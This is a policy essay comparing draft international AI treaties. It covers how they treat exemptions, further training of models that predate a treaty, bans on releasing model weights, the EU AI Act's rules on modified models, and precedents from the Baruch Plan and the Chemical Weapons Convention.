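The carve-out clauses name fields of activity, but the danger the drafters have in mind comes from what a model can do, which can vary widely within a field. Medical technology, for example, includes models that predict protein shapes, which may be of little use for anything else. It also includes models that read patients' notes, discuss symptoms and plan treatment. These need broad skill with language and reasoning, and a developer might train them largely on the same text as a general chatbot.

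"Safety evaluations" is an even less reliable label. Most evaluations test a model that already exists and don't need a large training run. For an evaluation that did need one, researchers might train a model to have a dangerous ability so they could study it. Although the purpose would be safety, the model could be more dangerous than an ordinary commercial one.

If the label refers to use, inspectors have to keep watching what people do with the model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI proposal, Scher (2025) discussed the related problem of checking that a start-up run by former AI researchers is really building a permitted product. Scher suggested interviews and resident auditors, like the two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, but was not sure that these methods would work. They also do little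 to address the risk that someone could steal the medical model and use it for another purpose.

A test of abilities would address the danger more directly, and the MIRI draft's rule on research offers a starting point. The Director-General could ask whether the proposed model would advance general cognitive abilities, wherever its owner planned to use it. One practical way to measure this is to compare the model with general-purpose models that people may already run. Before training, the company would build smaller versions below the cap, and evaluators would test them on tasks unrelated to medicine, such as programming, long-term planning and AI research. They would repeat the tests on checkpoints during the full run and stop it if the scores exceeded those of the existing models by an agreed margin.

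Reviewers could also examine the training data. A model trained only on scans has little opportunity to learn programming. If general text and code made up a large share of the data, reviewers would have reason to treat the application as one for a general-purpose model. They could do this check before training starts, and the MIRI draft already gives the technical body access to the data.

The tests would still sometimes be wrong. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. An exemption can tolerate some harmless models being refused. Refusing a harmless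 medical model would be a real loss to patients, but the company could try again with narrower data or a smaller run.

Poor results are less reassuring if the model is easy to retrain. Both drafts allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. That limit is one three-hundredth of the computation in our example, but it may be enough to bring out general abilities that the medical model already has. Evaluators should therefore try retraining the model before they accept that it is narrow. If retraining brings out general abilities, requiring the company to use the model only for medicine would offer little protection once other people had the weights.

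## What may be done with models trained before the treaty takes effect?

The MIRI draft covers existing models through its definition of post-training, not in a separate article. Post-training includes any run that follows a model's pre-training and "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". The draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so an existing model may receive only a tenth of the computation that a developer could use to train a new one. People may keep running an existing model, however much computation its training took. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft has the same definition and cap.

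### Grandfathering by definition

Without the words about older models, a developer could escape the lower cap by calling further training pre-training. Suppose a company has a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and wants to spend another 9 × 10^23 FLOP training it on general web text. Technically, this run continues the model's pre-training, and it is below the 10^24 limit. But because the model predates the treaty, the run counts as post-training and uses nine times the compute allowed under the lower cap.

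The definition works less well for a training run that is half finished when the agreement enters into force. A company might by then have used 4 × 10^23 FLOP of a planned 8 × 10^23. If the half-trained weights count as an AI "created before" the agreement, the company may add only 10^23 FLOP to them. It could legally discard them and start again, though, because a run that starts after entry into force may use the full 8 × 10^23 FLOP with approval. Negotiators would probably want a clause on runs in progress.

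In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that they mean the cap for AIs that predate the agreement, but the draft's wording also applies it to new models. A developer could get approval to pre-train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP but could not then use another 2 × 10^23 to teach it to reason, even though the total would be well under 10^24.

Both drafts define training as any computational process that optimises a model's weights. This includes fine-tuning on a company's documents and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes the successful approaches more likely. Writing better prompts doesn't count, because it leaves the weights unchanged. For the same reason, a developer could presumably give an old model a search engine or let it work longer on each question.

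Reinforcement learning makes training computation harder to count, because generating the model's attempts is ordinary inference and can use much of the computation. The definition covers the whole process that optimises the weights, so the computation used to generate attempts should probably count towards the cap. Otherwise, a developer could generate them in one data centre as permitted inference and report only the much smaller job of updating the weights in another. An annex to the treaty would need to settle whether this computation counts.

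### Why the drafters allow continued use

The main reason is that nobody can recall published weights from every computer that has downloaded them. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. Large-scale further training is easier to stop because it requires a cluster of chips that the authorities have some chance of finding.

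This argument covers only open-weight models. A treaty could order a company that has kept its weights private to switch its model off, so letting such models run needs a different justification. The drafters argue that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer, though a treaty signed later would have to reassess this. They also argue that continued use gives states a reason to join, because members may keep operating AI chips under supervision.

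*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds a political argument for leaving current services in place. It argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, restraint causes more visible disruption, and that keeping these services reduces it. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so this extends the draft's reasoning rather than supporting it independently. The argument is still plausible, because a government could more easily tell voters that their chatbot will stop improving than that it will stop working.

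Even where running a model is permitted, inspectors would check that nobody is using the chips in declared facilities for prohibited training. Owners of smaller clusters above the 16-chip limit might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a facility could install slow cables that would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work.

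If these checks don't give enough assurance, the operator must power off the chips, even if it has only run a permitted model. Continued use therefore depends on verification technology that is still immature. Barnett points out that switching off chips would remove the economic benefit of inference and make restraint much more expensive.

The permission also lapses if a state leaves the agreement. During its 12 months' notice, the state must help the others ensure that it cannot deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds" after it leaves. On a plain reading, this includes DeepSeek-V3, which companies there could have run legally while their government was a member. The companies could keep the published weights, but the state would have to give up or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

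### How much training does 10^23 FLOP buy?

For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the allowance is about 3% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is 0.02%. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, and the allowance for each of these is less than 1%.

A small share of a very large run can still be a lot of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If a model uses 100 billion weights to process each token, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train it on about 170 billion tokens. A bank that wanted a model to learn its products and house style would need far less. The cap therefore allows developers to correct faults, update a model's knowledge and adapt it to a profession.

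Training a model to reason is more likely to exceed the cap. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by training the base version of V3 further. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1, which suggests that the additional training took about 10^24. This estimate is very rough because both totals are rounded, but the cap is only about a tenth of it. The MIRI draft would therefore probably have forbidden DeepSeek to turn V3 into R1, at least in a single run. Both drafts apply the cap to each run, not to the model's total training, so a developer might propose several smaller runs one after another, which inspectors could refuse or treat as one.

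The limit on unmonitored chips is a much weaker safeguard against illegal post-training than against illegal new models. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^23 in about 73. After the first week, the owner would be breaking the law by continuing without approval, but the hardware would not prevent it. Training an illegal new model would take the same cluster two years.

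At the same speed, a somewhat larger hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 12 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how easily outsiders could detect facilities of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can detect. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, has the same kind of air conditioning as many commercial buildings, and draws no more power than many ordinary businesses. Authorities would have to find it through sales records, informants or the people who worked there.

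A thousand H100s in a declared data centre could use up the whole allowance in 28 hours, so the time needed for the computation offers hardly any protection. The cap there depends on inspectors, who must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins.

The cap would also need regular revision. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, 10^23 FLOP would achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP today, close to the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the high end, it would pass that level within a year. The range is wide, the estimates are not specifically about post-training, and the treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow such progress, so the cap's future effect is uncertain.

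Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would create a security risk. Keeping the change longer requires the council's approval. The draft has no equally quick way to take an existing model out of use. If users discovered that an old model could do something dangerous, the Director-General could forbid almost all further training of it, but stopping people from running it would probably require amending the treaty.

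### Other ways to treat existing models

The higher the cap on training compute, the fewer existing models need special treatment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which four set compute thresholds. Only the MIRI draft limits post-training to a fixed number of FLOP, and it also has the lowest cap on new training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would block runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would require licences from 10^25 FLOP and set an absolute ban at 10^27, so a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be at half that limit. A high cap removes much of the difficulty over old models, but it also permits new ones far larger than those the MIRI drafters worry about.

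The most permissive rule would let people run and retrain existing models without restriction. It would preserve every current service and the research that depends on open weights, but it would largely defeat a low cap on new training, since companies could keep improving the best models they already had. Inspectors would not have to count FLOP, but they would have to establish that a model was old, because a developer could train a new model and present it as a heavily modified earlier one. To guard against this, developers could register a digital fingerprint of each set of weights before the treaty took effect, which would prove that the file existed by then without revealing its contents. To show that a later model descended from that file, the developer would still have to open its training records.

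A treaty could instead allow existing models to be used but not trained further. Services would continue, and the only improvements would come from better ways of using the models. However, developers could not fix the models themselves. If somebody found a reliable way to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, the company could filter its inputs and outputs but couldn't retrain the model to refuse. The model's knowledge would also go out of date. In a monitored data centre, inspectors might find a total ban simpler to check than a numerical cap, because any training of an old model would be a violation. Small changes to an open-weight model on a private computer would be practically invisible to them. None of the drafts compared here bans all further training, and the MIRI draft exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from approval.

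#### Licences

Licensing can apply to changes in a model or to its use. *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, applies it to changes. A developer needs a licence for a modification that increases the model's abilities, however much or little computation it takes. This rule would allow a very large training run without a licence if it only added more languages, for example, and regulators agreed that it left the model's other abilities unchanged. It could also cover a small run that had a large effect, which a compute cap would miss.

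The drawback is that somebody has to predict whether a modification will increase a model's abilities, and the difficulty of such predictions is what led other drafters to count computation instead. Regulators would have to test the model before and after training and agree on which improvements matter. A developer who guessed wrong would already have the more capable model by the time the tests were finished. Still, predicting the effect of a change to a known model should be easier than predicting the abilities of a new one, because the original is available for comparison.

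A licence for use would let existing models run for a transitional period, after which each would need approval. Governments could keep useful services and withdraw a model that failed a safety test. However, inspectors would have to know which models the world's chips were running. Barnett describes doing this either by detecting forbidden work, such as the development of biological weapons, or by verifying that chips run only approved models. Barnett proposes these measures only if someone has already built a catastrophically dangerous model, and warns that they may prove prohibitively difficult.

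Restricting the use of existing models is difficult because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett reports that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models come to about 1 terabyte, so such a model would fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. A serious licensing system for use would have to cover owners of far fewer chips than a cap on training does.

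#### Storage and deletion

Under a storage rule, a developer would stop running a model and place its weights under supervision. The model could then be used again for safety research, or if the treaty were relaxed. Customers would lose the service immediately, and the stored weights would be an attractive target for thieves. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that the developer had deposited the right model by running the deposited copy and comparing its answers with earlier ones, but it would be much harder to show that nobody had kept another copy.

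No draft compared here requires such storage. Barnett comes closest, proposing as a minimum response to a catastrophically dangerous model with unreleased weights that the developer's inference be monitored, along with continuous surveillance for attempts to copy the weights out. Barnett acknowledges that even this might come too late, because someone could have copied the weights before the surveillance started.

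Deletion is the strictest rule. Miotti's treaty in effect requires it, because it bans possession of models above the cap. Deletion would end the service, destroy the investment and make it impossible to study the model later. It would offer the strongest protection, but only if every copy was gone. Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across different chips, and developers save checkpoints during it. Even a tamper-proof record of the training would not prove that every copy was gone, because someone could have reconstructed the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. The developer would be in the best position to cheat this way because it has the best access to the hardware.

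A government that destroyed its models could not prove it to a rival. Deletion is therefore a poor basis for an agreement between states that distrust each other. A state that complied would lose its models while suspecting that the other had kept a terabyte of weights on a few disks.

A treaty could reasonably set different rules for open-weight and private models. For open-weight models, it can realistically either limit large-scale retraining or leave it unrestricted. For private models, it could also require a licence to operate, since regulators know who the operator is and the company has a business to lose. The MIRI draft treats the two alike, which is simpler and avoids penalising companies that kept their weights secure, but gives up some of the control that is still possible over private models.

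### How the European Union treats older and modified models

The EU AI Act gives companies more time to bring older models into compliance, but no permanent exemption. Under Article 111 as adopted in 2024, companies that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for such models. These requirements applied to later models from the start. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the 2027 deadline may have changed.

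The deadline concerns duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. It does not prohibit anyone from running an old model or training it further. The MIRI draft lets people run old models indefinitely without having to bring them up to a new standard, but it permanently restricts how much further training those models may receive.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also address when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on duties of its own. They use a relative test, under which the company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, and guidelines do not bind the courts as the Act does. A company that exceeds the threshold must document its changes, whereas exceeding MIRI's limit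 would be illegal.

The two tests give very different results for large models:

| Original training (FLOP) | One third of the original (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's 10^23 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.33 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 1 |
| 3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 10^24 | 10 |
| 5 × 10^24 (gpt-oss-120B) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1,700 |

A relative test makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a model. A company that adds 50% more training to another company's model has arguably made a new model, while one that adds 1% has mostly adapted the original. The test makes less sense as a limit on dangerous abilities, because it allows the most additional training for the models that are already the largest. Someone could spend 10^26 FLOP modifying a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and stay below the European threshold. That modification would use a hundred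 times the computation that the MIRI draft allows for a new model.

MIRI's absolute test is instead lenient with small models and strict with larger ones. With approval, a developer could give a model trained with 10^22 FLOP further training that uses ten times as much compute. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, since models that small have so far appeared harmless.

The absolute test is also easier to apply because inspectors need to measure only the new run. For a relative test, they must also know how much computation the original model took to train, and companies often don't publish that figure. When it is unknown, the Commission's guidelines use a third of the threshold for the type of model instead. The guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP, so the fallback is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For a model with systemic risk, the Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP,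 so the fallback is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

Neither test measures how a modification changes a model's abilities. By rounded figures for DeepSeek, turning V3 into R1 took about a third of the original computation, which is roughly at the European threshold and ten times MIRI's cap. If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold, the same improvement would be legal under the MIRI draft too. A treaty meant to keep abilities at their current level would need to lower its cap as methods improve, or add a rule like the one in *A Narrow Path* for modifications that use little computation but have large effects.

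## Can a treaty stop the release of powerful model weights?

A release ban works only on weights that somebody still controls. When a treaty enters into force, some powerful models will already be public, and others will be on the private servers of the companies that trained them. Developers or a joint laboratory may later train more under an exemption. States can order companies to keep existing weights private, and they can make secrecy a condition of approving new training runs. Neither measure works on a model that strangers have already downloaded. A 1-terabyte file, about the size of the top open models, takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

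A ban could still have some effect on weights that are already public. Governments could order hosting sites to remove the files, which would deter casual users, and could forbid people to publish improved versions.

### Which proposals restrict release?

Miotti's treaty has the clearest ban of the drafts compared here, since it prohibits the "transfer" of both existing and new systems above its cap. It doesn't define "transfer", so negotiators would need to state that publishing a model's weights counts as one.

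A less obvious rule applies to smaller models, those trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. The safeguards Miotti suggests for them include information security. If a government required developers to keep these models' weights secure, it would in effect forbid publishing them, even for models trained with as little as a thousandth of the main cap. The rule also covers users, so it would apply to a student who had downloaded a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, though no government could realistically check this.

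States are also expected to lower the treaty's thresholds as methods improve. Suppose a developer lawfully publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the parties later lower the cap to 3 × 10^23. Everyone who had downloaded the model would then possess it illegally. A workable release ban would have to apply a lower threshold only to later releases.

The emergency drills that Miotti proposes would help only with models whose weights are private. The treaty's example is cutting off access to a model's application programming interface (API), through which customers use the model on the company's servers. That would not stop anyone from running a copy on their own computer.

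Other proposals restrict release less directly. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify states that meet AI safety standards, with a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Publishing a model's weights would make them available to uncertified states too, although a company could argue that a free download isn't trade.

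TAISC's thresholds, as Scholefield and colleagues report them, apply to training. Only the joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, so its publication policy would determine whether the public ever received the weights of new models that large. The thresholds would not stop a company from publishing an existing model above that limit. *A Narrow Path* would require licences for modifications that make a model more capable. Regulators could not enforce this requirement once the weights were public, so they would have good reason to forbid publication as a licence condition.

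The Conditional AI Safety Treaty doesn't ban the release of weights either, but a release would undermine one purpose of its security audits. Scholefield and colleagues explain that the audits are needed partly because an attacker who obtained the weights could remove a model's safety filters or train it for harmful tasks. Anyone could do the same with published weights. The safety institutes could reasonably treat a planned release as part of the risk they assess, but the treaty doesn't require them to.

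### What could a company publish under the MIRI draft?

Neither the MIRI draft nor the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft bans the release of weights. A company with a private model trained at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap on new training, could publish its weights the day after either agreement entered into force. It could also publish an old model that it had trained further within the post-training cap, or a new one from an approved run.

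States have more control over new models than over existing ones. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors can withhold approval from any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could first require a promise to keep the weights secret. The technical body could attach the same condition to an exemption. Inspectors have no approval to withhold for existing private models, which may include the most capable models in the world.

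The draft would track chips more closely than weights. Scher and colleagues would require each state to list its large chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. An owner who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. The draft doesn't require a register of weights or notice before someone sends them abroad.

Publishing model weights could also weaken a treaty's restrictions on non-member states. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might tighten these restrictions by cutting off non-members' access to AI models through APIs, but a non-member that had downloaded the weights would not need an API. It would still need chips, which the treaty would make hard to buy, but a few are enough to run a model.

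The draft's research rules might block some releases. States must prevent the publication of "Banned Research", which can include better methods for training general-purpose models. Weights are the product of a training method, not the method itself, so a company could perhaps publish its model's weights even if it were forbidden to publish the method. But nobody can run the weights without knowing the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations. If officials had classified a new architecture as banned research, the company would probably have to keep the whole model private. The rule would not cover a model with a familiar architecture, however capable it was.

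The Director-General's 30-day emergency power also covers the boundaries of restricted research. The Director-General might be able to use it to stop a planned release, if publishing weights can count as sharing research. But officials would have to learn of the plan in advance, and the draft doesn't require the company to tell them.

The omission fits the drafters' decision to leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models, particularly on the risk that they could help someone develop biological weapons. They list this as a preparatory step, and it is not part of the agreement.

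### The American AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly had a rule on the export of model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added new controls on chips and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

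The rule required a licence to export such a model, regardless of when the developer had trained it. It did not ban anyone from training, owning or running one. In these respects it resembled a release ban that covers existing private models but does not restrict their current users.

The American export rule exempted open weights. American export controls generally don't apply to published technology, and the bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because controlling them would have achieved little. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. A treaty that copied the rule would not cover publication, which is the hardest kind of transfer to reverse.

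The American threshold was far above the computation used to train the open models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had used about 3% of that amount. A treaty that adopted this threshold would let developers publish models trained with up to 100 times the computation that the MIRI draft allows for new training.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden companies, hold back innovation and damage relations with countries it placed in a lower tier. The reversal shows how easily one government can undo such a policy, but it provides no evidence on whether controls on weights work, because the rule was never really tested.

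A ban on publishing model weights could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Scher and colleagues discuss the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court decided whether the doctrine violated the right to free speech. A company that wanted to publish its weights could raise a similar objection. Cryptography is a closer precedent because, like model weights, it is software that people can copy. American arms-export rules restricted its spread until 1996.

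### How much could a ban keep private?

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes open models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months. The exact lag depends on the test, and a model can match a rival's scores without being as useful in practice. But if the lag is, say, six months, then when the treaty takes effect the public will already have models about as capable as the best private ones from six months earlier, and a release ban could keep only the most recent six months of progress out of public hands.

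Open models catch up with private ones because their developers keep training new models, which the compute cap would largely stop. To match a private model trained at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer limited to 10^24 would need methods 500 times as efficient. This would take between five and six years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues take from past trends, or about a year and a half at 60-fold, the top of the range that Barnett cites. These estimates are very rough because they treat computation as equivalent to ability and ignore further training of open models, but they suggest that keeping a model private would matter for much longer under a treaty than it does now.

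Stopping theft would become more important for the same reason. Without a cap, stolen weights soon lose their value because competitors train better models. Under a cap, stolen weights might remain among the best in the world for years, so thieves would have more to gain and companies would have to protect their weights for longer.

Miotti's treaty also leaves 60 days between the second ratification and entry into force, during which a company that opposed the treaty or wanted attention could legally publish its best model. States that sign a treaty are generally expected not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but this duty is vague and doesn't bind companies directly. To ban releases effectively, governments would have to agree on a temporary ban when they announced the negotiations.

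### Who should hold unreleased weights?

The simplest arrangement is to leave the weights with the developer, as the MIRI draft does. The company knows how to run the model and has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors. The cap would strengthen that reason, since nobody could lawfully train a larger rival. But the reason could disappear if the company failed or its model fell behind. A company with little left to sell might publish its weights to attract users or hurt a competitor. A release ban would also need to cover the sale of the company, or a foreign buyer could acquire the weights that way.

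A national government could reduce the risk of publication by providing stronger physical security. Scher and colleagues, discussing AI chips, note that the American government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation. It might be able to acquire weights in a similar way. Other countries would then worry about what it did with the model. The MIRI draft allows inspections to be less intrusive at sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be likely to run the model. Government custody could therefore make secret use harder to detect.

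Sealed storage suits a model that nobody needs to run. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. States could protect stored weights in a similar way by encrypting them and splitting the key, so that neither the United States nor China could take the file and open it alone. Hidden copies would remain a problem, and either government could block legitimate safety research by withholding its part of the key.

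The last option is to transfer the weights to the joint laboratory, which would keep the most capable existing models in one supervised place and let the laboratory's researchers study them. Companies would presumably want compensation, and governments would have to trust the laboratory more than they trust one another.

After a transfer, the laboratory could also lawfully run a model far above the cap because of grandfathering, and use its exemption to train that model further than anyone else was allowed to. Suppose it received a model trained at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and added 10% more computation. The additional training would be 500 times the MIRI draft's post-training cap, and the laboratory would have started at the existing frontier without doing the original run.

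Even a limit on the laboratory's training might not prevent this. If TAISC's limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP applied separately to each run, the laboratory could train the inherited model with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's total training computation would then be about 21 times the limit. To close this gap, the treaty should count the computation already used to train any inherited model towards the laboratory's limit. The laboratory could then run and examine the model but not train it further unless the member states raised the limit.

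Under that rule, a transfer could reduce the need for an exemption, because researchers could test safety methods on the best existing models instead of training new ones above the cap. They would still need an exemption to try out a fundamentally different design at full scale, but it would be narrower than a general right to exceed the cap.

### The case for openness, and the reply

Open weights are valuable to researchers because they make it possible to look inside a model. Scholefield and colleagues distinguish "black-box" tests, where an auditor sees only the model's answers, from "white-box" tests, where the auditor can examine the weights and internal calculations or retrain the model. They report a recommendation that public auditors with security clearance perform the most sensitive tests. With an open model, any university can do white-box research without clearance or the developer's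 consent. This access matters for a treaty meant to give people time to solve the safety problem.

The competition argument for open weights is also stronger under a compute cap. A new company could not train a rival to the largest private models, so a release ban would protect the companies that already owned them. Open weights would let others offer the same service at lower prices or adapt the models for customers the original developer ignored. Regulators could limit prices or require the owner to license the model, but they would be managing a monopoly that the treaty had helped create.

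Poorer states have a further reason to want open weights. A government with a few chips can run an open model in its own language and keep its citizens' data in the country. If it depends on an API, a foreign company can raise the price, and a foreign government can order the company to end the service. Miotti's treaty offers these states only a promise to cooperate in good faith on sharing the benefits of safe AI. One reader in an online discussion of the treaty, *international treaty for global compute caps*, wondered whether even this promise would make some countries less likely to join. If so, a binding guarantee of access would be even harder to negotiate.

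The main objection to openness is that it removes the controls developers use to respond to misuse. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor their services for users trying to make biological weapons, although it is unclear how well this works. When a model runs on someone else's computer, the company cannot monitor its use or suspend the user's account. The Centre for Future Generations warns that openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse, even if the developer has good intentions.

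Testing before release doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model's abilities can grow after training ends. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting an old model might make it perform much better. If that made a private model dangerous, the company could change the service or switch it off. If the model was open, everyone who had the weights could use the discovery, and the government could not undo the release. A mistaken delay is easier to correct, because the government can still allow the release later.

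How much a release adds to the danger depends on what is already public. If an equally capable open model exists, forbidding a company to publish its own would protect very little and would deprive researchers and poorer states of a useful alternative. For this reason, the American rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. A treaty could use a similar comparison to allow a company to publish weights if independent tests showed that the model was no more dangerous than those already available, even after testers tried to retrain it for harmful tasks.

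More capable models could remain private, with supervised white-box access for outside researchers and guaranteed API access for member states. This would preserve much of the research benefit of open weights but not the independence they give, since a government relying on an API would still need someone else's permission to use the model. That loss matters, but for models well beyond anything public it seems smaller than the risk of a release that nobody could reverse.

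## How did earlier treaties treat exempt facilities and existing stocks?

Long before anyone proposed an AI treaty, governments had to decide who could keep working with atomic bombs, nerve agents and smallpox, and which existing warships, warheads and trade laws they could keep despite new rules. Some of the exceptions stayed small for decades, while others grew or lasted far longer than planned.

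### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his plan to a new United Nations commission in June 1946. It was the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, according to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security, license all other atomic work, and have the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives.

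Baruch gave two reasons for the Authority's monopoly. The Authority could recognise a secret bomb project only if it knew more about bombs than anyone else. Inspection would also be simpler, because a dangerous plant held by anyone else would be a violation whatever its owner's purpose. Draft AI treaties that reserve large training runs for one laboratory would simplify inspection in the same way.

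The Authority's own plants would be dangerous, since a country that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months. Baruch wanted the plants and stockpiles spread around the world, whereas the proposal for the AI consortium MAGIC favors a heavily guarded site.

The Baruch Plan let the United States keep its existing bombs for a time. Once the control system was working, the Americans would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones they had and give the Authority their full technical knowledge. Baruch wanted the Authority's charter to set out the stages or a way of moving between them, but he offered no dates. American compliance also depended on the country's constitutional processes, so Congress could have refused. The plan did not limit how many bombs the United States could build in the meantime. The American stock grew from about nine weapons in 1946 to around 170 in 1949.

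Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would destroy their atomic weapons first and detailed controls would come later. In a telegram from Moscow, the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith (1946), reported that Gromyko had called for a ban on making and using atomic weapons and for the destruction of existing stocks. Gromyko's draft gave states three months to destroy them.

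Each sequence put one side at risk. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would open its territory to uranium surveys and give up its atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement then collapsed, the Americans would still have their weapons and would know where the Soviet uranium was. The Soviet proposal required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch also insisted that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator, which the Soviet government would not accept.

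The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and notes that it failed. The commission endorsed its main ideas at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces Soviet documents suggesting that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, the sequence gave them a defensible reason to refuse. The plan exempted the Authority and grandfathered the American bombs, and the United States, which benefited from the grandfathering, would also have had the most influence over when the exemption took effect.

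### A small exemption for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, bans weapons made from any toxic chemical. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. Armies wanted small amounts to test masks, detectors and antidotes, and doctors had used nitrogen mustard, also on the list, against cancer since the 1940s. The negotiators allowed production for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, but limited it in several ways.

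The limits are in the convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces. A state may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must make them at a "single small-scale facility", apart from the smaller amounts below:

| Where | Purpose | Yearly production | Declaration and inspection |
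|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Any of the four | Within the state's one-tonne limit | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | Up to 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

The annex also restricts the equipment. No reaction vessel in the single facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These rules limit how fast a government could make a large amount if it cheated, much as the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit slows an undeclared training run. They are also easy to check, because inspectors can measure the vessels, which is more reliable than judging a government's intentions.

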